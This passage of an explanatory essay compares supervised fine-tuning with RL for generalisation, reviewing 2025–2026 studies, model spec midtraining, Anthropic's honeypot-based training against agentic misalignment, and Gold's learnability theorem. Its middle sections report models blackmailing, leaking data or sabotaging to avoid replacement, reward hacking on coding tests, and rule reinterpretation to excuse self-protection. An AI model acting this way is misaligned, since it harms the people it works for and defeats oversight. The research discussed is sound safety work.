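A lack of negative feedback can't fully explain the gap. If every demonstration uses compass directions, the data fit "use the directions the prompt asks for" and "always use compass directions" equally well. This resembles the hotel whose demonstrations never show a refund above £50, but here RL also trained only on compass directions, so its scores couldn't separate the two rules either.

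### Longer training and better solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that many experiments of this kind stopped too early, used poor solutions or started from weak models. They add that Chu and colleagues' demonstrations had no long chain of thought, the working a model writes before answering.

They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, on 20,480 maths problems. Each came with one long solution from a larger model, and a program had checked the final answer. One pass through the data took 80 steps and gave the familiar result: a large gain in maths and mixed results elsewhere. The researchers then continued for seven more passes. These are averages over three runs, in per cent:

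| Test | Before | 20 steps | 80 steps | 640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 95.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

After one pass of SFT on maths, the model was worse at following instructions than before training. By the end, it was about 4 points better than at the start, so stopping early would have given a misleading result.

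Answer length followed a similar course. The average science answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,000 in the first 20 steps and then shrank to 9,000. The model apparently copied the length of the demonstrations before it could use that length. On one geometry problem, an early version reached an equation it couldn't solve and ran out of space, while the final version found and corrected its own arithmetic error.

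Repeating examples also helped. With 640 training steps in both cases, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science test, compared with 46.8% for a single pass through 20,000 examples. Training for too long can lower scores, though. With 16 passes and a high, constant learning rate, they fell on most tests, including maths.

The quality of the solutions made a large difference. Ren and colleagues replaced the long solutions with human-written ones to the same problems, which were mostly short and sometimes skipped steps. The programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, and even the maths score fell, from 77.8% to 74.8%. With short solutions from the larger model, the scores were higher, at 40.3% and 82.4%.

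Ren and colleagues also tried long solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. These solutions contain almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, but they raised the maths score to 91.5% and the programming score to 43.8%. Ren and colleagues think the model learned general procedures from them, such as checking a result and going back after a failed attempt.

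Long solutions also contain a form of the negative feedback that critics say demonstrations lack. For example, a solution might include a sum that comes to 23, a note that it should be 24, and a new attempt. SFT still trains the model to reproduce the failed attempt, but also the correction that follows, and a model can learn the two together.

The same training didn't work well on a weak model, a Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, whose scores fell from 58.9% to 56.2% in maths and from 9.1% to 7.0% in programming. Its programming answers still averaged about 29,000 tokens, against fewer than 13,000 for the larger model, and on one number problem it proposed checking the same three numbers dozens of times until it ran out of space. Ren and colleagues describe its gains as marginal or negative on every test. That is a little too harsh, since its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge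 and reasoning, rose from 22.0% to 33.7%. Size wasn't the only factor, because InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger than Qwen3-14B but started out worse at maths, gained less than a point in maths from the Countdown solutions. This fits LIMA's assumption that demonstrations mostly draw on what a model has already learned in pretraining.

Ren and colleagues also ran RL on the same problems for the same number of updates. The better of their two RL runs reached 51.2% on the science test, compared with 63.3% for SFT. They don't conclude that SFT is better in general, partly because the methods used different amounts of computation. SFT also had worked solutions from a larger model, while RL had only scores for the model's own attempts. They didn't repeat Chu and colleagues' tests with changed rules, so their results are better evidence against the slogan than against that experiment.

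### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

RL usually trains a model on far more answers than SFT. In a typical run, the model writes eight rollouts for each problem and learns from all of them, while the SFT model it is compared with gets one correct answer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, removed this difference in stages. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on about 17,000 maths problems, built matching SFT datasets, and tested each model on twelve benchmarks of other kinds of reasoning. The base model averaged 33.8 and the RL model 43.8.

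They first matched the problems, with one correct rollout for each. The SFT average was 34.9 with answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and 38.7 with answers from the RL-trained model. Leaving out problems the model never solved during RL cut the data by about a third, to some 10,000 answers, but improved the results outside maths.

Next they matched the number of correct rollouts that RL had produced for each problem, which gave about 39,000 answers. Training on these greatly improved SFT's results, leaving it only slightly behind RL. Finally they matched the total number of rollouts by adding about 98,000 with wrong final answers, making about 138,000 in all. SFT on this set averaged 43.7, level with RL.

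| Training | Number of answers | Average outside maths |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 33.8 |
| SFT, one correct answer each, from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, one correct answer each, from the RL model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, one correct answer each, 70% RL model and 30% Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, all rollouts, from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT, all rollouts, from the RL model | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
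| SFT, all rollouts, 90% RL model and 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |
| RL | about 138,000 | 43.8 |

Mixing the two sources helped at both sizes, by 1.4 points with the small dataset and 0.7 with the large one. Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than RL. Their results are more consistent with equal performance than with an SFT advantage, because 44.4 and 43.8 each have a standard error of about 0.4 and each comes from a single training run. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture averaged 42.6 and RL 42.5.

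Some of the original gap may also have little to do with reasoning. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would earn about 10%. The score was most likely this low because the marking program often couldn't find a final answer. Without MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, the gap between this model and RL shrinks from 9 points to 3.

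### More than one reference answer

One of Hou and colleagues' control experiments comes close to directly testing the complaint about single reference answers. They kept the amount of training fixed and varied the number of different rollouts the model saw for each problem, from eight seen once each to one seen eight times. Scores outside maths were lower with fewer different rollouts. Repetition may help a model, as Ren and colleagues found, but repeating a problem with a new answer seems to help more than repeating it with the old one.

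Extra answers are especially useful for showing uncommon methods. If a model solves a certain problem by symmetry in 10% of its rollouts, the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers uses symmetry is $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%.

Hou and colleagues had another model label the methods in the rollouts and found 138, such as proof by contradiction and the pigeonhole principle. Data with one rollout per problem covered 101 methods, while data with eight covered 132, close to the 137 that appeared during RL. The researchers then trained a model on data without the rarer methods. It used those methods in 40 correct answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 for a model whose data included them.

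They also prove a theorem about a much simpler model, which has one attention layer. Each question has $K$ correct answers, one of them common in the demonstrations and the others rare. RL rewards every correct answer equally, and after training each has a probability close to $1/K$. SFT favours the common one. The test then uses new questions for which only one of the $K$ answers is still correct:

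- After RL, the chance of error is at most of order $1/K^3$, whichever answer is correct.
- After SFT, the same holds if that answer made up at least $1/\log K$ of the demonstrations for its question.
- If its share was $1/K$ or less, SFT gives it a probability of at most one half.

The even split after RL depends on the model starting out equally likely to use each correct method. A real model that already uses one correct method more often will tend to keep doing so, because RL reinforces likelier answers more strongly.

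These results suggest that better data can repair much of the harm from single reference answers, as more replies would in the barking dog example. Even then, the model could learn how much better one reply is than another only from how often each appears.

### Copying wrong answers

The results from the rollouts with wrong final answers are harder for the critics to explain. SFT trained the model to reproduce all 98,000 of them as if they were correct, and the model still improved.

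Hou and colleagues think this worked because most of the text in these rollouts was sound. They had two models examine samples of 10,000 wrong rollouts, and the models judged the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. The researchers checked 200 labels from each model by hand and found 3 and 15 mistakes. If a 40-line solution goes wrong on line 35, SFT raises the probability of 34 good lines and 6 bad ones. Sound steps also recur across rollouts, while errors tend to occur in different places, so any given sound step probably appears in the data much more often than any given error.

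In a further test, they replaced about 10,000 of the wrong rollouts with new correct ones. The average went from 43.7 to 43.4, so the new correct answers were no more useful than the wrong ones they replaced. The swap affected only about a tenth of the wrong rollouts. It also doesn't show that wrong answers are harmless in general, because a solution with a slip near the end is still mostly good, while advice to drug a dog contains nothing useful to copy.

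### On-policy data

The strongest SFT results in this study came mostly from training on answers written by the RL-trained model. SFT on 138,000 answers from Qwen3-14B alone scored about 7 points below RL. SFT did well by copying a model that had already learned from judgements of its own output, as it did with GPT-4's answers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment. The results are good evidence that demonstrations can pass on what a model learned through RL, but much weaker evidence that demonstrations could have replaced RL.

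Oddly, the stronger model was the worse teacher. A common explanation is that much of RL's advantage comes from on-policy data, and Ren and colleagues cite several papers that link the two. The RL-trained model started as the same base model, so its answers stay close to what the base model would have written. Under the SFT loss, a reference token that the model already gives a probability of 0.9 gets a push of only 0.1 on its logit, whereas one with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95. A demonstration in a different style contains more of these improbable tokens, many of them unimportant, and learning them can disturb other things the model does with the same parameters. On-policy data could also explain Chu and colleagues' result, where the scores alone couldn't have taught the model the new rules.

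SFT can use on-policy data too. Suppose the model samples its own answers, a checker keeps the correct ones, and SFT trains on those. Let $r_k$ be 1 if answer $k$ is correct and 0 if not, and let $\bar r$ be the average. The average push on answer $k$'s logit is then

$$\sum_j p_j r_j\left(\mathbb{1}[j=k] - p_k\right) = p_k\,(r_k - \bar r),$$

which is the same as in the simplest version of RL. In the dog example, the checker drops the sleeping pills, and the average push on their logit is $0.1 \times (0 - 0.9) = -0.09$, even though they never appear in the training data. Without the checker, every $r_k$ is 1 and the average push is zero, so all of the learning comes from dropping answers.

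SFT can therefore lower the probability of particular wrong answers by leaving them out of a sample where they would otherwise have appeared. But this matches RL only if the model writes new answers as it changes and someone or something decides which to drop, and that process is itself RL by Goldberg's definition.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, arrived at the same method by simplifying an RL algorithm. To make reasoning models write shorter solutions, they gave a reward of 1 to correct answers under a length limit and 0 to all others. They also removed the step that rescales scores within each group and the penalty for moving away from the original model. These changes reduced the algorithm to SFT on the model's own short, correct answers.

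On five maths tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.0% to 59.9% after this training, and the model's average answer shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186. An RL method that produced answers of similar length scored 57.8%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to on-policy data.

Another possible cause is that RL makes almost no use of some training examples. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, studied models that process both images and text. They had each model answer every training example eight times and called an example easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. RL learns almost nothing from the easy and hard examples because all eight answers get the same score, while SFT trains on all the examples.

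Lu and colleagues then ran SFT on each group separately, with the same number of examples from each. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained to classify photographs, the hard examples raised accuracy on similar photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it on artistic versions of the objects by 14.1 points. The medium examples raised both, by 7.3 and 1.4 points. When the researchers removed the hard examples before SFT, the model generalised better than one trained with RL.

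This agrees with Hou and colleagues' finding that SFT improved when they left out problems RL had never solved. It also resembles Gekhman and colleagues' result that learning new facts makes a model less accurate on facts it had already learned. The two explanations overlap, since a model that never solves a problem can't produce a correct on-policy answer to it.

### Answers that a program can check

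Nearly all of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. Researchers used such a program to choose the demonstrations, find the problems that were too hard and measure the results. No such program can reliably check whether advice about a neighbour's dog is considerate, or whether an assistant should believe a customer who claims to be a book's editor. Developers who want to filter demonstrations of that kind need human judges or a reward model, which can make mistakes that a program checking a sum would not.

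Better reasoning also doesn't guarantee safer behaviour. Ren and colleagues found that training on long maths solutions improved their models' science and programming but also made them comply with more harmful requests. In Sharma and colleagues' tests of instruction following, LIMA's results on malicious requests were among its weakest. Anthropic has used SFT to teach values more directly, in experiments comparing demonstrations of good behaviour with and without the reasons for it.

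## The view that demonstrations leave out the reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same demonstrations, in which the assistant expresses cheese preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. When asked about other subjects, one copy favoured affordable art, clothes and transport, while the other took pro-American positions on economics and culture.

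The copies differed because of an earlier stage of training. Li and colleagues had written two versions of a model spec, the document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. Both versions contained the same cheese preferences, but one explained them by a concern for affordability and the other by a liking for American things. Each copy trained first on synthetic documents about one version, then on the demonstrations. The researchers call this first step model spec midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, because mentioning the two together wasn't enough.

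People who draw a general lesson from this think that demonstrations leave out the reason for the behaviour they show, and that a model may therefore pick up the wrong one. Suppose a learner is weighing two rules, "prefer what is affordable" (A) and "prefer what is American" (B). After it sees a set of demonstrations D, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

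Both rules predict cream cheese over Brie equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1, and it would still be 1 after ten thousand demonstrations of the same kind. The learner therefore keeps whatever leaning it started with. The documents seem to have worked much as a change in the starting odds would, although SFT isn't literally Bayesian inference.

Negative feedback doesn't solve this by itself. A preference pair that marks cream cheese as better than Brie fits both rules just as well as the demonstration does. To tell the rules apart, someone has to think of a case where they lead to different choices, such as an expensive American cheese against a cheap French one, and a demonstration of that case would also distinguish them. In the hotel example, the assistant found such a case itself by proposing the £400 refund. Developers can't find all such cases in advance, and giving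 a reason might cover the ones they miss.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models and got weaker results. Documents about American values can make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese. Li and colleagues' claim is that the documents also change what the model learns from the cheese. To isolate that effect, Baines and colleagues measured how often a model showed the value, $T$, after each combination of training, and computed

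$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}.$$

If the four rates were 70%, 35%, 50% and 30%, the combination would add 15 points beyond the two separate effects. Testing six models on two values produced twelve such figures. Six were clearly positive, one was barely positive, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model showed an effect of 16 points for American values and none for affordability, and Mistral Nemo showed the reverse. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of this variation may be noise. Even so, the cheese experiment is stronger evidence that documents can settle an ambiguity than that they do so reliably.

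### An agent that may be replaced

Li and colleagues' more serious test concerns agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. The model handles a company's email and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by, for example, leaking company data or endangering an employee. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations, so the test was far outside the training distribution.

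For this experiment, the researchers wrote a spec that explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. These are the average rates of misaligned behaviour:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
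| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row follows the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about its rules before answering. Li and colleagues write that neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to the results of combining them. That is true of Qwen2.5, but on Qwen3 the demonstrations with reasoning alone removed most of the problem.

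The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach a similar misalignment rate. On Qwen3, the reduction was about 60-fold for demonstrations without written reasoning and 10-fold for those with it. But the advantage shrank as the researchers increased the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. At the top of that range, SFT with written reasoning caught up on Qwen3, and both methods brought misalignment close to zero. A harder test might still show a difference, but the result suggests that enough demonstrations can match the effect of the documents if they include reasoning.

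This part of the study has held up better than the part about cheese. Baines and colleagues measured 3% for the released Qwen2.5 models and 11% for the released Qwen3 models, and 6% and 11% for the versions they retrained themselves.

If the problem is that demonstrations leave out the reasons, a spec with reasons should do better than an equally long spec without them. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added explanations, and the third instead added enough detailed subrules to match the second's length. Both additions improved the models' behaviour, but explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets a rule to excuse something harmful. For example, it might argue that its own deletion would be an irreversible action of the kind a rule was meant to prevent. Qwen2.5 reasoned this way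 20% of the time after training on the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

So more detail helps, whether or not it takes the form of reasons. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) compared rules with no reason, rules that applied because the constitution assigned them, and rules based on a value. It found little difference between the three after RL had rewarded models for breaking the rules. The value was America's interests, an odd basis for a rule against causing harm, so a better reason might have made more difference.

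### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic had the same problem with its own models. In a fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short public account of its response. In a longer account with the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think the main cause was that nearly all the safety training had used ordinary chat, without the tools that an agent has.

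They measured misalignment with honeypots, which are scenarios that offer the model a tempting way to misbehave. Three of these involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the bait in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different sets of demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Tokens | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
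| Resisting similar honeypots | about 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting similar honeypots, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write scenarios that closely resembled the tests, collected its answers, and kept about 10,000 in which it resisted the temptation. But SFT on these demonstrations removed less than a third of the misalignment. Choosing the answers by their scores from Anthropic's reward model worked even less well. The researchers think the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at identifying the right action in these situations.

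Next they had Claude write new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation. The instructions told it to think carefully about its role, be open about what it was doing and leave final decisions to people. The researchers then trained the model on the answers without these instructions. The assistant behaved well in both datasets, but the new answers discussed its ethics and values at greater length. Misalignment fell to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

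The plain answers did include some reasons. Kutasov and colleagues quote one in which the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. In an answer produced with the added instructions, the assistant lists its objections to falsifying records and then looks for a legitimate way to challenge an unfair decision. In at least some of the data, then, the experiment compares short reasons with fuller ones.

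### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, a user describes a dilemma in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant advises them. The dataset doesn't put the model itself in a honeypot.

In an example that the researchers chose at random, a security architect at a power company describes a rule that a person must approve any automated defence affecting more than 10% of the network. Attackers have been exploiting the wait for approval, so the architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number because it doesn't know the grid and the decision belongs to the people responsible for it. It asks what caused an earlier incident in which an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, then suggests letting the system take small, reversible steps by itself while people approve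 the ones that could interrupt the supply.

Training on three million tokens of such advice lowered misalignment as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots. The advice scenarios are also much less like the test than the honeypots are, so the result is harder to explain as memorised behaviour.

The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude wrote each answer with instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, the company's version of a model spec. Another copy of Claude, given the relevant part of the constitution, then rewrote the answer. Without this rewrite, misalignment was 19%, almost as high as with no training. Leaving out a similar rewrite of the users' questions resulted in 2% misalignment, which was within the margin of error.

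Kutasov and colleagues take the success of this dataset as a sign that it teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. The ablation shows that the content of the answers matters, but it can't isolate the effect of the reasons, because a rewrite can also improve the advice, the tone and the choice of what to mention. A cleaner test would keep the advice the same and remove only the explanation.

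The model trained on advice had the best overall score in an older version of Anthropic's automated audits, which look for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots improved the honeypot scores but didn't lower misalignment in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had trained on such honeypots and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on something close to the test can therefore hide a problem without fixing much of it.

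### Why reasons might carry over

All the datasets in the table were demonstrations used for SFT. The researchers chose SFT because it let them try many datasets quickly, and they report similar effects when they used the same prompts in RL. The results therefore count against demonstrations of good behaviour without the reasons for it, but not against SFT itself. The training loss is the same as in the barking dog example, but the reference answer is better.

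The loss also suggests how reasons could help. If an answer consists of some reasoning $r$ followed by an action $a$, its probability after the prompt $x$ is

$$\pi(r, a \mid x) = \pi(r \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, r).$$

A bare demonstration trains the model to take an action in a situation, while a demonstration with reasoning trains it to produce certain considerations and act on them. Falsifying a record and blackmailing an engineer have little in common on the surface, but "I shouldn't deceive or coerce the people I work for" applies to both. If a new situation prompts that thought, the model has already learned to act on it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that this happened inside Claude. The reasoning here was part of the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the separate reasoning that Claude can do before replying.

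SFT can also teach a model more than the final action in a demonstration. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic transcripts of tool use. This made the model more likely to leak information and blackmail people in tests, and removing the harmful actions from the data didn't meaningfully help. Training on transcripts that another model had written to be harmless also made these behaviors more common, so part of the increase may come from training on any tool use.

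Kutasov and colleagues extended the idea by training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. In the stories, a narrator can explain why a character acts as it does. A large enough collection cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later RL aimed at harmlessness.

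The model learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation resembles Schulman's argument about unknown facts, since the constitution is new to the model. A document presents the information in the same form as most of the facts the model has already learned.

### Tests beyond Anthropic's own

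Anthropic, which has an interest in the success of this work, designed the training, wrote the main tests and graded the models. Claude also wrote most of the training data. The company reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on its blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar honeypots, so its score is weak evidence. Good results on a few scenarios may not extend to others. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in simulated workplaces and found them in models from several companies, including Claude models released after the change in training.

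In June 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported trying both methods on Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote demonstrations in which the assistant gave difficult advice in line with a list of desired traits, then tested the model in quite different situations. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm a delusion. In another, an automated auditor pressured it over five turns. SFT improved the results on all four safety tests, though sometimes only mildly. Training on documents improved most of them, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's other abilities.

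The team also tried the critics' remedy by pairing each good answer with one from a model that hadn't been told about the desired trait, then training Gemini on the pairs. The results were sometimes slightly better than with SFT, but the training was harder to keep stable. The team concluded that the extra information didn't justify the added difficulty. This is evidence against the idea that teaching values always requires negative feedback, although the rejected answers were mostly ordinary replies that lacked a trait. Examples of serious misbehaviour might have taught the model more.

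Some of the team's own demonstrations taught the model the wrong behavior. The team wrote examples in which the model responded to unclear requests by asking for clarification. Each example was sensible on its own, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the user asked what 1 + 1 was. This is another case of underspecification, because "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask" both fit a dataset in which every request is unclear.

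OpenAI had less success with documents. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on documents about AIs that behave badly. They then trained both copies in mathematics, coding and other reasoning. On the agentic tests, the two copies' average scores didn't differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained without the documents.

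The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had found that such material could make a model's behaviour better or worse. They were mostly fictional scenarios that included an AI's reasons for its choice but didn't explain a spec. OpenAI also left out safety training, so its models never received the demonstrations that Li and colleagues had combined with their documents. The experiment is good evidence against relying on documents alone, but much weaker evidence about combining documents with demonstrations.

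### Reasons or their wording

A model might also learn to repeat a reason without acting on it. Google DeepMind's early models could list the desired traits when asked, but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

Baines and colleagues found a sharper version of this problem in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which ranks crews by rules such as who has had the least work this year, or it can choose the cheapest crews. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations with ones that favoured the lower price, that figure fell to 13%, although the model described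 and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

Baines and colleagues call this surprising, but the odds formula suggests why it could happen. An ambiguous demonstration multiplies the odds by 1, so even thousands of them leave the odds unchanged. If a conflicting demonstration favours price by 9 to 1, three of them multiply the odds for price by 729, which turns odds of 100 to 1 for the charter into about 7 to 1 against it. Real models evidently need more than three examples, but the documents have to outweigh all the opposing evidence.

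In Li and colleagues' email scenario, the documents gave more protection. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the demonstrations there, Qwen2.5's misalignment rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them.

The charter documents also had limited influence on rules that no demonstration used. The researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the demonstrations. One model followed these two clauses 53% of the time after training on the documents and 19% without that training. For another model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The effect was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples. This is disappointing if reasons are supposed to cover cases that developers didn't think of. However, many of the charter's clauses are procedural tie-breakers, which are hard to derive from the spirit of the other clauses.

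RL doesn't remove the ambiguity. Baines and colleagues used either SFT or RL to train another model on voyages where both rules led to the same crew. RL rewarded the model for choosing the correct crew, whatever its reason. The documents about the charter made a difference of 34 points after SFT but only 8 points after RL without written reasoning, which left the model mostly choosing the lower price.

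Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied what happens when RL rewards a model for cheating on programming tests, which often leads it to misbehave in unrelated situations. Before RL, they trained one model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a helpful way to find flaws. The model defended this view when questioned, but still became broadly misaligned after RL, more so than a model that hadn't trained on the documents. Other documents, which linked cheating with particular ethical stances, did influence the model's later behaviour as intended. Jose and Stastny think documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

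Stating briefly in the training prompt that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case was more effective. The model still learned to cheat but didn't become broadly misaligned. The wording may have to fit the situation closely. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, an experiment with SFT on more realistic cheating, only prompts close to the one used to generate the data prevented the wider misbehaviour. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, RL rewarded the same cheating with and without the statement, so the scores alone didn't determine what else the model learned from cheating.

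## Can correct answers alone show which answers are wrong?

With the hotel's refunds, the cheese preferences and the trading voyages, the demonstrations fit more than one rule. Learning theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s. They usually assume the learner has unlimited memory and computing time, so any failure must come from the examples or from how the learner uses them. Goldberg's story of the careless teacher is an informal version of their results.

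### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold set out the basic problem in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). His learner is like a child who hears many correct sentences and very few labeled as mistakes. A "language" here can be any set of items, such as grammatical sentences or permitted refunds. The learner has a list of candidate sets, one of which is right. It receives members of the right set one at a time, and every member eventually appears. After each one, the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right set, even if it doesn't know it has reached that point.

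Suppose the hotel pays refunds in whole pounds. The candidate rules are "up to £1", "up to £2" and so on without end, plus "any amount". The learner sees only approved refunds.

If the real limit is £50, no approved refund will ever rule out the guess that the hotel refunds any amount. The learner could instead always guess the lowest limit that fits the refunds it has seen. This works if the limit is £50, because someone eventually gets £50 back. But if the hotel has no limit, the learner keeps raising its guess and is never right.

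Every strategy fails for at least one of the candidates. To succeed at a hotel with no limit, the learner has to switch to "any amount" at some point, perhaps when the largest refund so far is £300. But a hotel with a £300 limit could have approved the same refunds, and nothing it approves later will contradict "any amount". The learner could return to £300 if no larger refund appears for a long time. But then a hotel with no limit might wait that long before each larger refund, and the learner would keep changing its guess forever.

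A single rejected refund of £51 rules out "any amount" and every limit above £50. If the learner eventually sees every amount, labelled as approved or rejected, it can work through any list of candidates and settle on the right one by always choosing the first that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate listed before the right one will eventually contradict a label.

Gold's negative result applies to essentially any interesting collection that contains an infinite language, according to *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025). *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) gives the exact condition for success, which Dana Angluin proved in 1980. Each candidate needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains. The £50 refund is a tell-tale for the £50 limit. "Any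 amount" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of refunds also fits a limit equal to the largest refund in the set. The condition fails even for the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. It holds for pattern languages, each of which contains all the strings that fit one template, such as "Dear X, thank you for your Y".

*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes several small changes to the problem that can also remove the difficulty. In one, the learner may name a short list of candidates. For the refunds, the two guesses "any amount" and "up to the largest refund so far" are enough. Such a list doesn't help an assistant much when a guest asks for £400, because the assistant has to act on one of the guesses.

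Peng and colleagues made another change, closer to demonstrations with reasons, by giving the learner a record of the steps a machine took to accept each example. With these records, correct examples are enough at every level of the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. If the hotel's manager writes "approved, because £38 is under our £50 limit", the learner has the rule after one refund. Written explanations are usually much less exact than a machine's record, though.

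### Detecting false statements

Gold's problem is to find the whole rule. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is no easier to determine only whether a language model ever produces a false statement. The detector in the proof receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any particular statement. It must eventually settle on the right verdict.

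A learner that can identify the set of true statements can easily detect whether a model produces false ones by comparing the model's possible outputs with that set. To prove the reverse, Karbasi and colleagues use a detector to build a learner. They give the detector each candidate set as if it were a model's output. The detector eventually rejects candidates that contain a false statement, while the incoming true statements rule out candidates that omit one. Eventually, the first candidate to survive both checks is the correct set. A detector that could learn from approved refunds whether an assistant ever pays too much could therefore also be used to find the hotel's limit.

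With labelled errors, detection becomes possible for every countable collection, meaning any collection whose members can be put in a numbered list. Whenever a statement arrives labelled "false", the detector checks whether the model would produce it and raises an alarm if so.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for RLHF. The support is rather weak, because this detector doesn't generalise. It catches an error only after someone has labelled that exact statement, so the guarantee depends on people eventually labelling every false statement. Real feedback covers a tiny fraction of them, and the paper leaves open how many labels a detector needs.

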